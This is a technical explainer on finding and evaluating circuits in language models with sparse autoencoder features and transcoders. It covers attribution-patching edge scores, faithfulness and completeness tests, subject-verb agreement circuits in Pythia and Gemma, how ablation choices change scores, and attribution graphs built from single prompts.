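For SAE features, RelP's main advantage is speed. Jafari and colleagues rebuilt the subject-verb agreement circuits of Pythia-70M and found that RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as those from ten-point integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and found that RelP was slightly better for SAEs on MLP outputs but not for SAEs on the residual stream. Both studies tested whole circuits, so they provide only indirect evidence about the accuracy of individual feature scores. Unlike integrated gradients,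 RelP also needs rules suited to each model architecture.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the ordinary gradient but adds a correction for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the example, this raises the estimate from 0.16 to 0.29, still far below 0.8. A multi-step version handles such cases by dividing the change into smaller steps. The paper also found that the correction must use the curvature of the whole network from the node to the output. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature within the component, and a correction using only the component's curvature produced errors above 750 percent.

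### Scoring an edge

Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy extended attribution patching from nodes to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Their method outperformed Conmy's earlier program, which tests edges by replacing activations. They found that this success didn't depend on extremely accurate approximations, since ranking the important edges above the others can be enough to find a circuit.

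Marks and colleagues define the effect of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d by a hypothetical change. Let d take the value it would have if u were at its contrast value, but leave everything else that u directly affects unchanged. The effect of the edge is the resulting change in m. Their estimate is a product:

edge score = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (contrast value of u − clean value of u).

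The published edge formula calculates each of the two slopes from a single gradient at the clean input, whereas each node score uses an average of ten gradients. A saturating connection can therefore again get too low a score.

The product is enough to score an edge from the residual stream into an attention or MLP layer, or from one of those layers back into the residual stream. An edge between two successive points in the residual stream needs a correction. An earlier feature u can affect a later feature d directly, because the stream carries it forward, or indirectly, through an attention or MLP feature. The slope of d with respect to u includes both routes, but the graph already has edges for the indirect one, so the uncorrected product would count it twice.

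Suppose that u is a singular-noun feature, h is a feature in the MLP, and d is a later feature that favours singular verbs. All three are active on "The teacher", and u falls from 4 to 0 on "The teachers". The slopes, again invented, are:

- h with respect to u: 0.5
- d with respect to h: 0.6
- d with respect to u, by all routes: 0.8
- m with respect to d: −0.25

Without a correction, the edge from u to d would score −0.25 × 0.8 × (−4) = +0.8. The detour through h accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the 0.8 slope, which leaves 0.5 for the direct route, so the corrected score is −0.25 × 0.5 × (−4) = +0.5. The edge from u to h scores −0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−4) = +0.3, and the two edges together add up to the uncorrected score of +0.8. If the total slope had been 0.3, the direct edge would have scored zero. In a real model, the correction subtracts the detours through every intermediate node, including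 the SAE errors.

Arora and colleagues compared direct effects with total effects in graphs of MLP neurons. Total effects also include routes through the neurons in between, so they isolated direct effects by blocking gradients through the intermediate MLP layers. Direct effects gave better circuits. Keeping about 10 percent of the candidate edges preserved over 80 percent of the model's performance.

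Edges that end in an SAE error are harder to score. In Pythia-70M, an error is a vector of 512 numbers, each with its own slope with respect to u, and finding these slopes one by one would take 512 backward passes. But the edge score depends only on a weighted sum of the slopes, where each weight is the slope of m with respect to the corresponding number. If the weights are held constant, this sum equals the slope of a single quantity, the weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues therefore use one backward pass to find the weights and a second to find the slope of that quantity. This is called the Jacobian-vector trick, after the Jacobian, the table of all slopes between two sets of numbers.

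### Features that switch on or off

Unlike node scores, edge scores have a weakness when d is clearly inactive on the clean input. The SAE sets negative results to zero when it computes d, so a tiny change in u leaves d at zero. The slope of d with respect to u is therefore zero, and so is the edge score.

A feature that favours plural verbs may be inactive on the clean input "The teacher" and strongly active on "The teachers". It can still get a high node score, because m has a slope along its direction. But the formula gives no edge into it from the plural-noun feature, even if the latter activates it. Pairs with the plural prompt as the clean input can reveal the connection.

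Li measured how much such switching matters, mainly in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position (16 out of 32,768 in the Pythia-70M dictionaries). A feature just below the cut-off has the value zero, but a small increase in its score can make it jump to a substantial value while another feature drops to zero. On five pairs of SAEs in neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. For one Pythia-70M pair, the standard gradient prediction of the next layer's feature values had a median relative error of 0.739. Li reduced this to 0.121 by applying the predicted changes to all features, active or not, and selecting the top 16 again.

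The standard prediction's error was only 0.075 for SAEs that keep every positive value, like those Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, so their edge scores are probably much less vulnerable to this problem. However, Li weakened or removed features that were already active, whereas a singular-to-plural contrast also activates inactive ones. The Gemma Scope SAEs may be more vulnerable because their features jump from zero to a learned cut-off, but Li did not measure SAEs of this kind.

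Predicting the feature values better didn't help predict the model's output. Li wrote the predicted values back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb with the true change. The standard prediction had an average error of 0.146, and the corrected one 0.285, which was worse than predicting no change (0.237). The features that switch on and off produce too large a change in the activation. In the real model, a change in the SAE error cancels the excess, but Li's test held the SAE error constant. Edges that describe the features accurately can therefore still predict the output poorly if the graph ignores the SAE error.

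### Combining positions and prompts

Each pair of prompts produces its own set of scores, which Marks and colleagues combine in one of two ways. If the prompts follow a template, words in the same position have the same role, so the researchers average each node's score across prompts at each position.

In ordinary text, the fifth token may be a noun in one prompt and a comma in the next, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* adds up a feature's scores over all positions in each prompt and then averages these sums over the prompts. Each feature therefore appears in the circuit only once. The paper treats edges between features the same way.

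Adding a feature's effects over positions can hide the feature. If its effect is +0.5 at one position and −0.45 at another, the sum is only 0.05. Adding can also promote weak features, since an effect of 0.04 at each of ten positions sums to 0.4 and outranks a single effect of 0.3. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes both problems for edges between whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that cancellation removed 7 to 13 percent of the total absolute score in five models, and that 64 to 74 percent of the score was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The overall loss is modest, but individual edges can lose much more. These figures don't cover SAE features.

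Averaging over prompts can also exclude features that have strong effects on some of them. Suppose a feature responds to the word "secretary" and has an effect of 1.0 on the 5 percent of prompts that contain it and no effect on the rest. Its average is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 removes it, while a feature with an effect of 0.15 on every prompt stays. The circuit therefore omits the feature with the much larger effect on the "secretary" prompts. The threshold also removes a feature with an effect of +0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the other half, because its average is zero.

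Averaging absolute values would keep the feature with opposite effects but would still drop the one for "secretary", which can only be found by looking at prompts individually or in smaller groups. If a quarter of the prompts were about secretaries, that feature's average would be 0.25 and it would stay in the circuit. The mix of prompts in the dataset therefore affects the circuit even when every pair uses the same kind of contrast.

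### Applying the thresholds

Finally, Marks and colleagues apply one threshold to the nodes and another to the edges. Both use absolute values, so nodes that work against the correct answer can stay in the circuit along with those that support it.

They chose the thresholds partly to make the graphs readable. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they used 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, which left 86 nodes to label by hand. They used 0.2 and 0.02 for simple agreement, 0.4 and 0.04 for predicting the next number in a sequence, and 0.25 and 0.001 for predicting "to" after certain verbs and their objects. If a feature appears in one published graph but not another, the reason may therefore be the thresholds rather than a difference in the model.

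With a fixed threshold, the size of the circuit also depends on the contrast. If one contrast changes m by 4 and another changes it by 0.4, fewer nodes will usually pass a threshold of 0.1 under the second, even if the same features are responsible in the same proportions. Arora and colleagues avoid this by keeping a fixed number of top-ranked nodes. But that rule returns a circuit of the chosen size even when the contrast barely affects the behaviour and most of the scores are noise.

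## Checking a circuit, with subject-verb agreement as the example

To check a circuit, researchers keep it, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

m(M) is the full model's average metric over a set of prompts. To get m(C), the experimenter sets every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, position by position. To get m(∅), the metric for the "empty circuit", the experimenter does this to every node, which leaves the model with information about the task in general but not about the particular prompt. By definition, faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

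The invented four-feature model from the section on contrasts can serve as an example:

m = −0.5 f₁ + 0.1 f₂ + 0.2 f₃ + 0.4 f₄.

On "The teacher", the features for a singular noun, school, any noun and a plural noun have the values 4, 3, 5 and 0, so m(M) = −0.7. Their averages over the three prompts are 2.67, 2, 5 and 1.33, so m(∅) = 0.4. If the circuit contains only f₁, then

m(C) = −0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 1.33 = −0.27

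faithfulness = (−0.27 − 0.4) / (−0.7 − 0.4) = 0.61.

Adding f₄ raises the score to 1.09. The score can exceed 1 because the circuit omits the school feature, which pushes slightly towards "are" on this prompt. Without that push, the circuit's output favours "is" more strongly than the model's does. A circuit can also score close to 1 when it omits features with opposite effects, because those effects cancel.

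To test completeness, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and calculate the faithfulness of what is left, the circuit's complement. Ideally, this score is 0. In the four-feature model, the complement of f₁ scores 0.39. Because m is a sum in this model, the faithfulness scores of a circuit and its complement always add up to 1, so the completeness test adds no new information.

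In a real model the two tests can disagree. Suppose either of two features is enough for a behaviour, and the circuit contains one of them. The circuit has a faithfulness of 1, but so does its complement. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. If the behaviour instead needs both features, a circuit with only one has a faithfulness of 0, yet its complement also scores 0, the ideal result for completeness. Removing one necessary feature is enough to stop the behaviour, so a good completeness score doesn't show that the circuit contains all the necessary features.

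### The agreement experiments

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four sentence structures.

| Structure | Example of a clean input | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

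The two inputs in each pair differ only in the number of the verb's subject, which is "managers" in the second structure and "athlete" in the third. In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often be wrong.

The researchers varied the node threshold to get circuits of many sizes and tested them on pairs they had not used to find the circuits. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the performance, averaged over the four structures, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, it took about 500 features to account for most of the performance and about 50,000 neurons to account for half.

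This comparison favours features because the feature circuits can include SAE errors. An error node in Pythia-70M holds 512 numbers, while a neuron holds one. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach.

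Their measurements of the SAEs suggest why. Replacing the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The increase was at most 0.05 for attention outputs and 0.15 for MLP outputs. The residual stream carries everything earlier layers computed, so the dictionaries lose more there, and the most faithful circuits therefore depend partly on nodes that nobody can label.

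In the completeness test, ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place. Ablating neurons instead took hundreds of them to do the same in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Jafari and colleagues also found this gap between features and neurons in Pythia-70M when they chose the nodes with relevance patching (RelP). These results show that some of the features are indispensable but, for the reason above, not that those few features make up the whole mechanism.

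Marks and colleagues computed all the faithfulness scores for Pythia-70M starting at layer 2, the third of its six layers. They left out the first two layers because features there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences don't necessarily contain the same nouns as the sentences that produced the circuit. A feature for "athlete", for example, doesn't help on a sentence about secretaries. Leaving out these layers is a sensible way to avoid penalising a circuit for its vocabulary, but it means that errors in the early part of the circuit wouldn't change the score.

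The researchers also asked people to rate how interpretable the nodes were, from 0 to 100. Each rater saw the words on which a node was most active, some example texts, and the words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated the node. The circuit nodes in the table are the 30 with the largest estimated effects on agreement across a relative clause, or on a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a biography.

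| | Random sample | Agreement circuit | Profession circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they recruited them from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they acknowledge that this influenced the results. Raters often described a feature by its subject matter, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. That may be one reason the agreement features scored lower than the profession features. A high rating also shows only that a rater saw a clear pattern, not that the pattern explains how the model uses the feature.

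### The circuit for relative clauses

Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit by hand. It explains how Pythia-70M chooses between "has" and "have" after prompts such as "The girl that the teacher sees". The model can't rely on the nearest noun, "teacher", because the subject of the missing verb is "girl".

The circuit has two pathways. In the first, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and later features promote verbs of the matching form wherever a verb might come. The second begins with the same noun features and adds features that mark where a relative clause starts and ends. Some of these respond to the word "that", one position after the subject. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number from several words back, and features in the final layers use it to favour "has" or "have". Some nodes in the graph promote the wrong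 verb.

A circuit of 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B works similarly, but also has features that detect whether the main noun of a noun phrase is singular or plural and stay active on every word until the phrase ends. In "The girl that the teacher sees", such a feature could keep the information that "girl" is singular available from "girl" to "sees".

Pythia-70M's circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85 percent of its features with its circuit for relative clauses. Many of the same features detect the start of either kind of phrase, so the model seems to skip over both when matching the verb to its subject. The circuits for the other two structures overlap less with these, although they contain many of the same noun and verb features. Those two circuits use a higher node threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

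The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21. Suppose that ablating every node leaves the two verbs equally likely, and that the full model has a metric of 4, which makes the correct verb about 55 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit would then have a metric of 0.84, which makes the correct verb only 2.3 times as likely. It would usually give the correct verb the higher probability, but by a much smaller margin than the full model.

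Marks and colleagues accepted this low score to keep the graph readable. The Gemma-2-2B circuit also scores 0.21. The score doesn't show where the missing 79 percent comes from. It could come from many weaker features that do the same jobs, in which case the description of the two pathways would still be right, or from a third pathway whose features all fall below the threshold.

### How the score depends on the test

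Marks and colleagues replace ablated nodes with averages, but they could have used zeros or values from the contrast prompt. The next table shows the results of all three methods for two circuits from the four-feature model, again on "The teacher".

| Circuit | Replacement values used to find it | Faithfulness with averages | With values from "The teachers" | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, f₄ | From "The teachers" | 1.09 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
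| f₁, f₂, f₃ | Zeros | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Each circuit gets a perfect score when the test uses the replacement values that produced it. The first circuit scores badly with zeros because it omits f₃, the feature for any noun, which always pushes towards "are". Replacing f₃ with its average or contrast value keeps that push, but replacing it with zero removes it.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders measured such differences in circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the correct name. They had ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages at every position where the circuit didn't include them.

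Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100 percent. Ablating with values from other prompts gave lower scores than ablating with averages, and ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Other choices of method put the score above 100 percent or below zero. The circuit did better on sentences where the repeated name came first, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages.

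The faithfulness score also depends on whether you combine the prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's metric is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3.3 / 4.1, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300 percent, which average to 188 percent. In the IOI data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that is faithful on average can still match the model poorly on many individual prompts.

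One of their experiments shows that the right circuit can depend on the ablation. They used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt of the same length. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which makes the edge seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the information, which makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had treated the circuit for zeros as the correct answer, so three search methods that use values from other prompts appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit for the kind of ablation they used.

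Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Activations averaged over IOI prompts still carry the information that a name comes next, so a circuit can score well without the mechanism that computes it. Similarly, when a verb comes next in every prompt of an agreement dataset, the averages can supply that information, and faithfulness then measures only how well the circuit chooses the verb's form.

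*Circuit Condensation* (2026) confirms that the differences can be extreme. It describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits with values from contrast prompts. Using averages instead reduced the accuracy of circuits for completing Python function documentation to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

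These tests examine which nodes are in the circuit, whatever the replacement value, but not what researchers say the nodes do. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a node's value with one from another prompt that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a feature only detects a plural subject, its value on "The doctors" should work equally well on "The teachers". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports early results in which even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to meet than a test that replaces values with averages. The paper still relies mainly on averages, though it notes that they can put the model in unnatural states and remove variation the model needs.

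A search that optimises a circuit's performance can also create a mechanism that the model doesn't use. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* notes that similar methods achieved good results on image tasks only by choosing which parts of a network with random weights to keep. Marks and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they rank nodes by their effects in the original model and test on new pairs. Another useful check is to compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for 75 circuits, and each outperformed all 100 of the random circuits it was compared with.

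### Whether neurons do as well

In a later comparison, Arora and colleagues did not find the large advantage of features over neurons. They used the same four structures in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Two changes account for most of the difference. The first is using neurons inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output. The MLP's final matrix multiplication spreads each inner neuron's effect over the whole output, so a circuit may need many output numbers to reproduce the effect of one neuron. When both kinds of circuit were scored with integrated gradients, those built from inner neurons were about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits, and the second change, switching from integrated gradients to RelP, removed the remaining difference.

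The earlier results from Jafari and colleagues suggest that the first change matters more. They also used RelP, but in Pythia-70M they still had to ablate hundreds of neurons to match the effect of a few features.

The 200 neurons aren't directly comparable with the 1,500 for Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues used a larger model and tested one kind of component at a time, so the attention layers kept running when they tested MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues included every kind of layer in one graph. It is fairer to compare features with neurons within Arora and colleagues' study, where the two kinds of circuit are about the same size. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, and a dictionary four times as large for Gemma-2-2B made little difference to the size of the feature circuits.

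A small circuit of neurons may still be harder to read. In a 500-neuron circuit for prepositional phrases, Arora and colleagues found a layer 17 neuron that is active on plural nouns in several languages. A layer 30 neuron responds to the English word "it" and, with the opposite sign, to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neurons in the middle layers tended to represent the subject's number, and those in the last layers the verb's, much as in the Pythia-70M circuit. But the researchers worked this out by examining example texts. The automatic label for the plural neuron refers to "words indicating qualities or categories" for positive values and the plural suffix for negative ones. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

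Agreement circuits can be even smaller. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1B on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". The circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on Wikipedia text.

They replaced faithfulness with a measure they call sufficiency, because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit when the circuit may be a single component. They give the circuit the values it has on the contrast prompt, leave the rest of the model on the clean prompt, and measure how far the output moves towards the output on the contrast prompt. If the metric is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the contrast prompt, and the swap lowers it to 0, sufficiency is 50 percent. They also measure necessity, the share of the metric that disappears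 when they replace the circuit's values with averages.

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test by carrying only the difference between singular and plural. Features that the model needs equally on both prompts stay in place outside the circuit, so the test misses them, as the indirect effect does. Yao and colleagues therefore describe their circuit as the main channel for agreement, not the complete mechanism.

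They also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1B chose the right verb on both prompts of a pair 99 percent of the time after 2,000 steps and 95 percent after 143,000 steps, when training ended. But the early model relied on two attention heads to carry the subject's number to the verb, while the final model relied on a different head. Similar performance on the same sentences therefore doesn't imply the same circuit, even within one model.

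### Two cases where feature circuits fell short

Agreement prompts follow a fixed pattern, which may make them unusually easy to explain with one circuit. In an experiment with Gemma 2B, the model instead had to name the first letter of words that begin with E. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "Mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with "Elephant has the first letter:". The metric was the model's score for "E" minus its average score for the other 25 letters. The candidate nodes were the features of one SAE at layer 5.

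Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had effects about ten times as large as any other, so a small circuit would probably contain just those two. But on about 20 percent of the prompts, including one with the word fragment "Env", a different feature had the largest effect. These other features were not near-copies of the main two. Their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the main two in only 6 percent of these cases (1 would mean the same direction). Nearly a quarter of the features in the dictionary have a similarity that high.

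This is a real but limited case of the averaging problem from the previous section, because the experimenters identified failures from estimated effects and didn't run the two-feature circuit to see whether it gave wrong answers. The main features may have been enough to give the right answer on many of those prompts, even though another feature mattered more.

Researchers reimplemented the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to explain single predictions of GPT-2 small, and applied it to five prompts with no contrast prompts. They reasoned that if a circuit explains a prediction, the strongest feature just before the output should promote the predicted word. It did for only two of the five. For "Copyright (C", the feature promoted closing parentheses, and for "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". One of the other three was "Make America Great", which the model completed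 with "Again" at 95 percent probability. There the strongest feature promoted capitalised transition words in general.

Even in the two successful cases, tracing the graph backwards didn't help. Most of the features feeding into the last feature had no clear meaning, and two of the three strongest were the same for both prompts. Ablating a single feature with a clear meaning usually had a sensible effect on the output, so the difficulty was connecting features into an explanation. The experimenters blamed dictionaries that describe each layer separately, but five prompts are too few to establish that. Also, without a contrast, the graphs had to account for everything that made the word likely, not just one difference between two prompts.

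## Finding circuits without matched pairs

Many behaviours have no natural minimal pair. To study agreement, a researcher can change "teacher" to "teachers", but it isn't clear which word to change in "Make America Great" to learn why a model continues with "Again". Methods that don't use matched pairs still compare the model's activity with something else, such as zeros, averages or a separate group of prompts.

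### Circuits for clusters of text

Marks and colleagues used zeros to find circuits for behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They searched The Pile, a large collection of text, for places where Pythia-70M confidently predicted the correct next token. The model had to give that token a probability of at least about 90 or 74 percent, depending on the experiment. Many confident predictions only repeat earlier text, so the researchers left out cases where the same answer had followed the same token earlier in the context.

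They then grouped the contexts by what happened inside the model. In different versions, they described each context by the model's activations, by the estimated indirect effects of its neurons or features, or by the gradient of its loss with respect to its weights. For most versions they took 8,192 contexts and calculated how similar any two were from the angle θ between their vectors:

similarity = 1 − θ/π.

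The similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Spectral clustering then divided the contexts into groups with high similarity. For the weight gradients, the researchers used 100,000 contexts, too many to compare every pair, so they used k-means clustering, which assigns each context to the nearest of k centres.

Each cluster became the dataset for a circuit search, with the metric m = −log P(correct next token). Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change m. They found thousands of circuits this way, choosing almost none of the prompts by hand. However, this metric doesn't compare the correct token with a specific wrong answer. If the correct token is "4", a feature that makes every number more likely can score as highly as one that favors "4" over other numbers.

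One cluster consists of sequences that continue with the next number. In its circuit, early features detect tokens such as "3", and later ones also respond to "iii" and "Three". General succession features in layer 3 increment many numbers and letters, while narrow induction features respond when the text that came before a particular number appears again, as in "Chapter 3 … Chapter". Both contribute to a layer 5 feature that promotes "4" in such lists. The filter for repeated text couldn't exclude this induction, because "Chapter 4" hadn't appeared yet.

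In another cluster, the next token is "to" before a verb. Early features detect verbs that often come before "to", such as "remember" and "require". One mechanism then handles words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". A second detects an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms affect the output in layer 5 but don't fully merge.

Each cluster seemed to represent a single mechanism until the researchers looked at its circuit. Because the scores are averages over a cluster, the graph alone doesn't show whether the model uses both mechanisms on the same prompt or different mechanisms on different prompts. For "to", the examples suggest that the mechanism depends on the sentence. Splitting the cluster and repeating the circuit search on each part could test this. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such clusters and circuits an open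 problem.

### Attribution graphs from a single prompt

An attribution graph explains a model's output on one prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method used here in 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that applies it to models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its features come from transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input h and predicts its output:

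z = f(W₁h + b₁)

predicted output = W₂z + b₂.

The list z contains the feature activations, most of which are zero. The function f prevents negative activations, and training sets the matrices and biases. Some transcoders predict only their own layer's output, while cross-layer transcoders also help predict the outputs of later layers. Cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuits but are harder to train.

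To build the graph, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, replace each MLP with its transcoder and add an error node for the difference between their outputs. The new model has exactly the same output as the original, but only on the prompt used to compute the errors. They then freeze the attention patterns (how much each position reads from every other position) and the factors that rescale the residual stream.

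Between the activation of one feature and the input to another, the model now only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target t is therefore

direct effect = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight depends on the direction s writes to, the direction t reads from, and the frozen attention between them. One backward pass from t gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes, including the errors and the input tokens. These effects are exact within the frozen model, so they avoid the linear approximation that can make gradient scores inaccurate. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to Gemma-3-4B, which processes images as well as text.

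The full graph is too dense to read, so users of circuit-tracer choose how much of the total influence to keep, for example 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges, and the library removes the rest. They then name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### What frozen attention hides

An invented example shows what freezing attention leaves out. Suppose a singular-noun feature at "teacher" has an activation of 4. An attention head at the last position reads from "teacher" with a strength of 0.8, and the rest of the path to a singular-verb feature has a weight of 0.5. The direct effect is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6.

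Suppose the head reads from "teacher" only because another feature marks that word as the subject. Without the subject feature, the strength would fall to 0.1 and the effect to 0.2. The subject feature is essential, but its edge to the verb feature has a score of zero if it sends nothing there directly. A singular-plural contrast could also miss the subject feature.

Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder circuits often miss features relevant to attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generation models, has the same limitation. Its graphs show where attention carries information but not why the model attends there. This matters most for behaviours such as IOI, where the model must choose which of two names to copy.

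Additional training can make the attention part of a graph simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that a version of GPT-2 with sparser attention needed 16.1 times fewer connections between positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the ordinary model to account for 90 percent of the attribution, averaged over ten graphs. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

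The transcoders' errors can hide mechanisms as well, just as SAE errors can.

### The target output as a contrast

Attribution graphs contain two implicit comparisons. The first is between a feature's activation and zero, because the feature's direct effect is its whole activation times a weight. The second depends on the output the researcher wants to explain.

A model calculates a raw score for each candidate next word by multiplying the final residual stream by a vector for that word. Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average of all these vectors from the target word's vector, so their graph shows why the word scores higher than an average word. The circuit-tracer library can also produce a graph for the difference between two words' scores. The next table again uses invented numbers, and neither feature in it affects the average word's score.

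| Feature | Effect on "is" | Effect on "are" | "is" minus average word | "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | +2 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Verb comes next | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The feature that predicts a verb is the more important one in the first graph and has no effect in the second. Changing the target changes the circuit even though the prompt stays the same.

Hanna and Ameisen encountered this problem when they studied planning in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next word is "an", because the word after that should be "accountant". They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model produced "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts that needed "an" but had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a".

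But these planning features carried only a small share of the total influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passed through features that signal an article and support both "a" and "an". If so, using the difference between the two articles as the target would remove most of that influence and make planning look more important.

Researchers can also bring in a second prompt after building the graph. Hanna and colleagues examined how Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found features for Texas. They found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44 percent, to "Sacramento", at 30 percent.

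The Oakland prompt served as a contrast here, although the search itself didn't need one. The experiment shows that these features can control the answer, but because the changes were so large, it is weaker evidence of what the features do at their normal values. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for individual prompts into one mechanism for a task.

### Learning which features to keep

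The methods so far score each node and then apply a threshold, which can keep a node but remove another that it depends on. For example, if a layer 10 feature affects the output only by activating a layer 20 feature, and the threshold removes the layer 20 feature, then keeping the layer 10 feature has no effect on the output.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report posted online, describes a search that chooses all the features together. Each feature at each token position has its own mask, a number between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 keeps the feature's value, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the average for that position. Training gradually pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. It rewards circuits that match the full model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one, and penalises circuits that keep many features.

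To scale to a model with 9 billion parameters, the researchers used only four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. They left out the SAE errors and argue that error nodes can make bad SAEs look better, because the less an SAE reconstructs, the more information its error node carries, and the fewer features the circuit needs for a given faithfulness.

The masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients did at the same size on Python code, subject-verb agreement and IOI. One mask circuit reached a faithfulness of 95 percent with fewer than 20 features. The advantage was large when the model had to predict the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance. It was smaller for agreement. The two methods did similarly in completeness tests, and integrated gradients sometimes did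 slightly better.

The researchers also used the dictionary circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. When code looks up a name that isn't among a dictionary's keys, Python reports an error that begins with "Traceback". The circuit depended heavily on features that detect repeated words, so the researchers wrote a dictionary with "Ethan" as a value instead of a key. Looking up "Ethan" should then give an error, but the model gave 66 percent probability to "1", the start of a number, and only 8 percent to "Traceback". This successful prediction on a new kind of prompt is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score.

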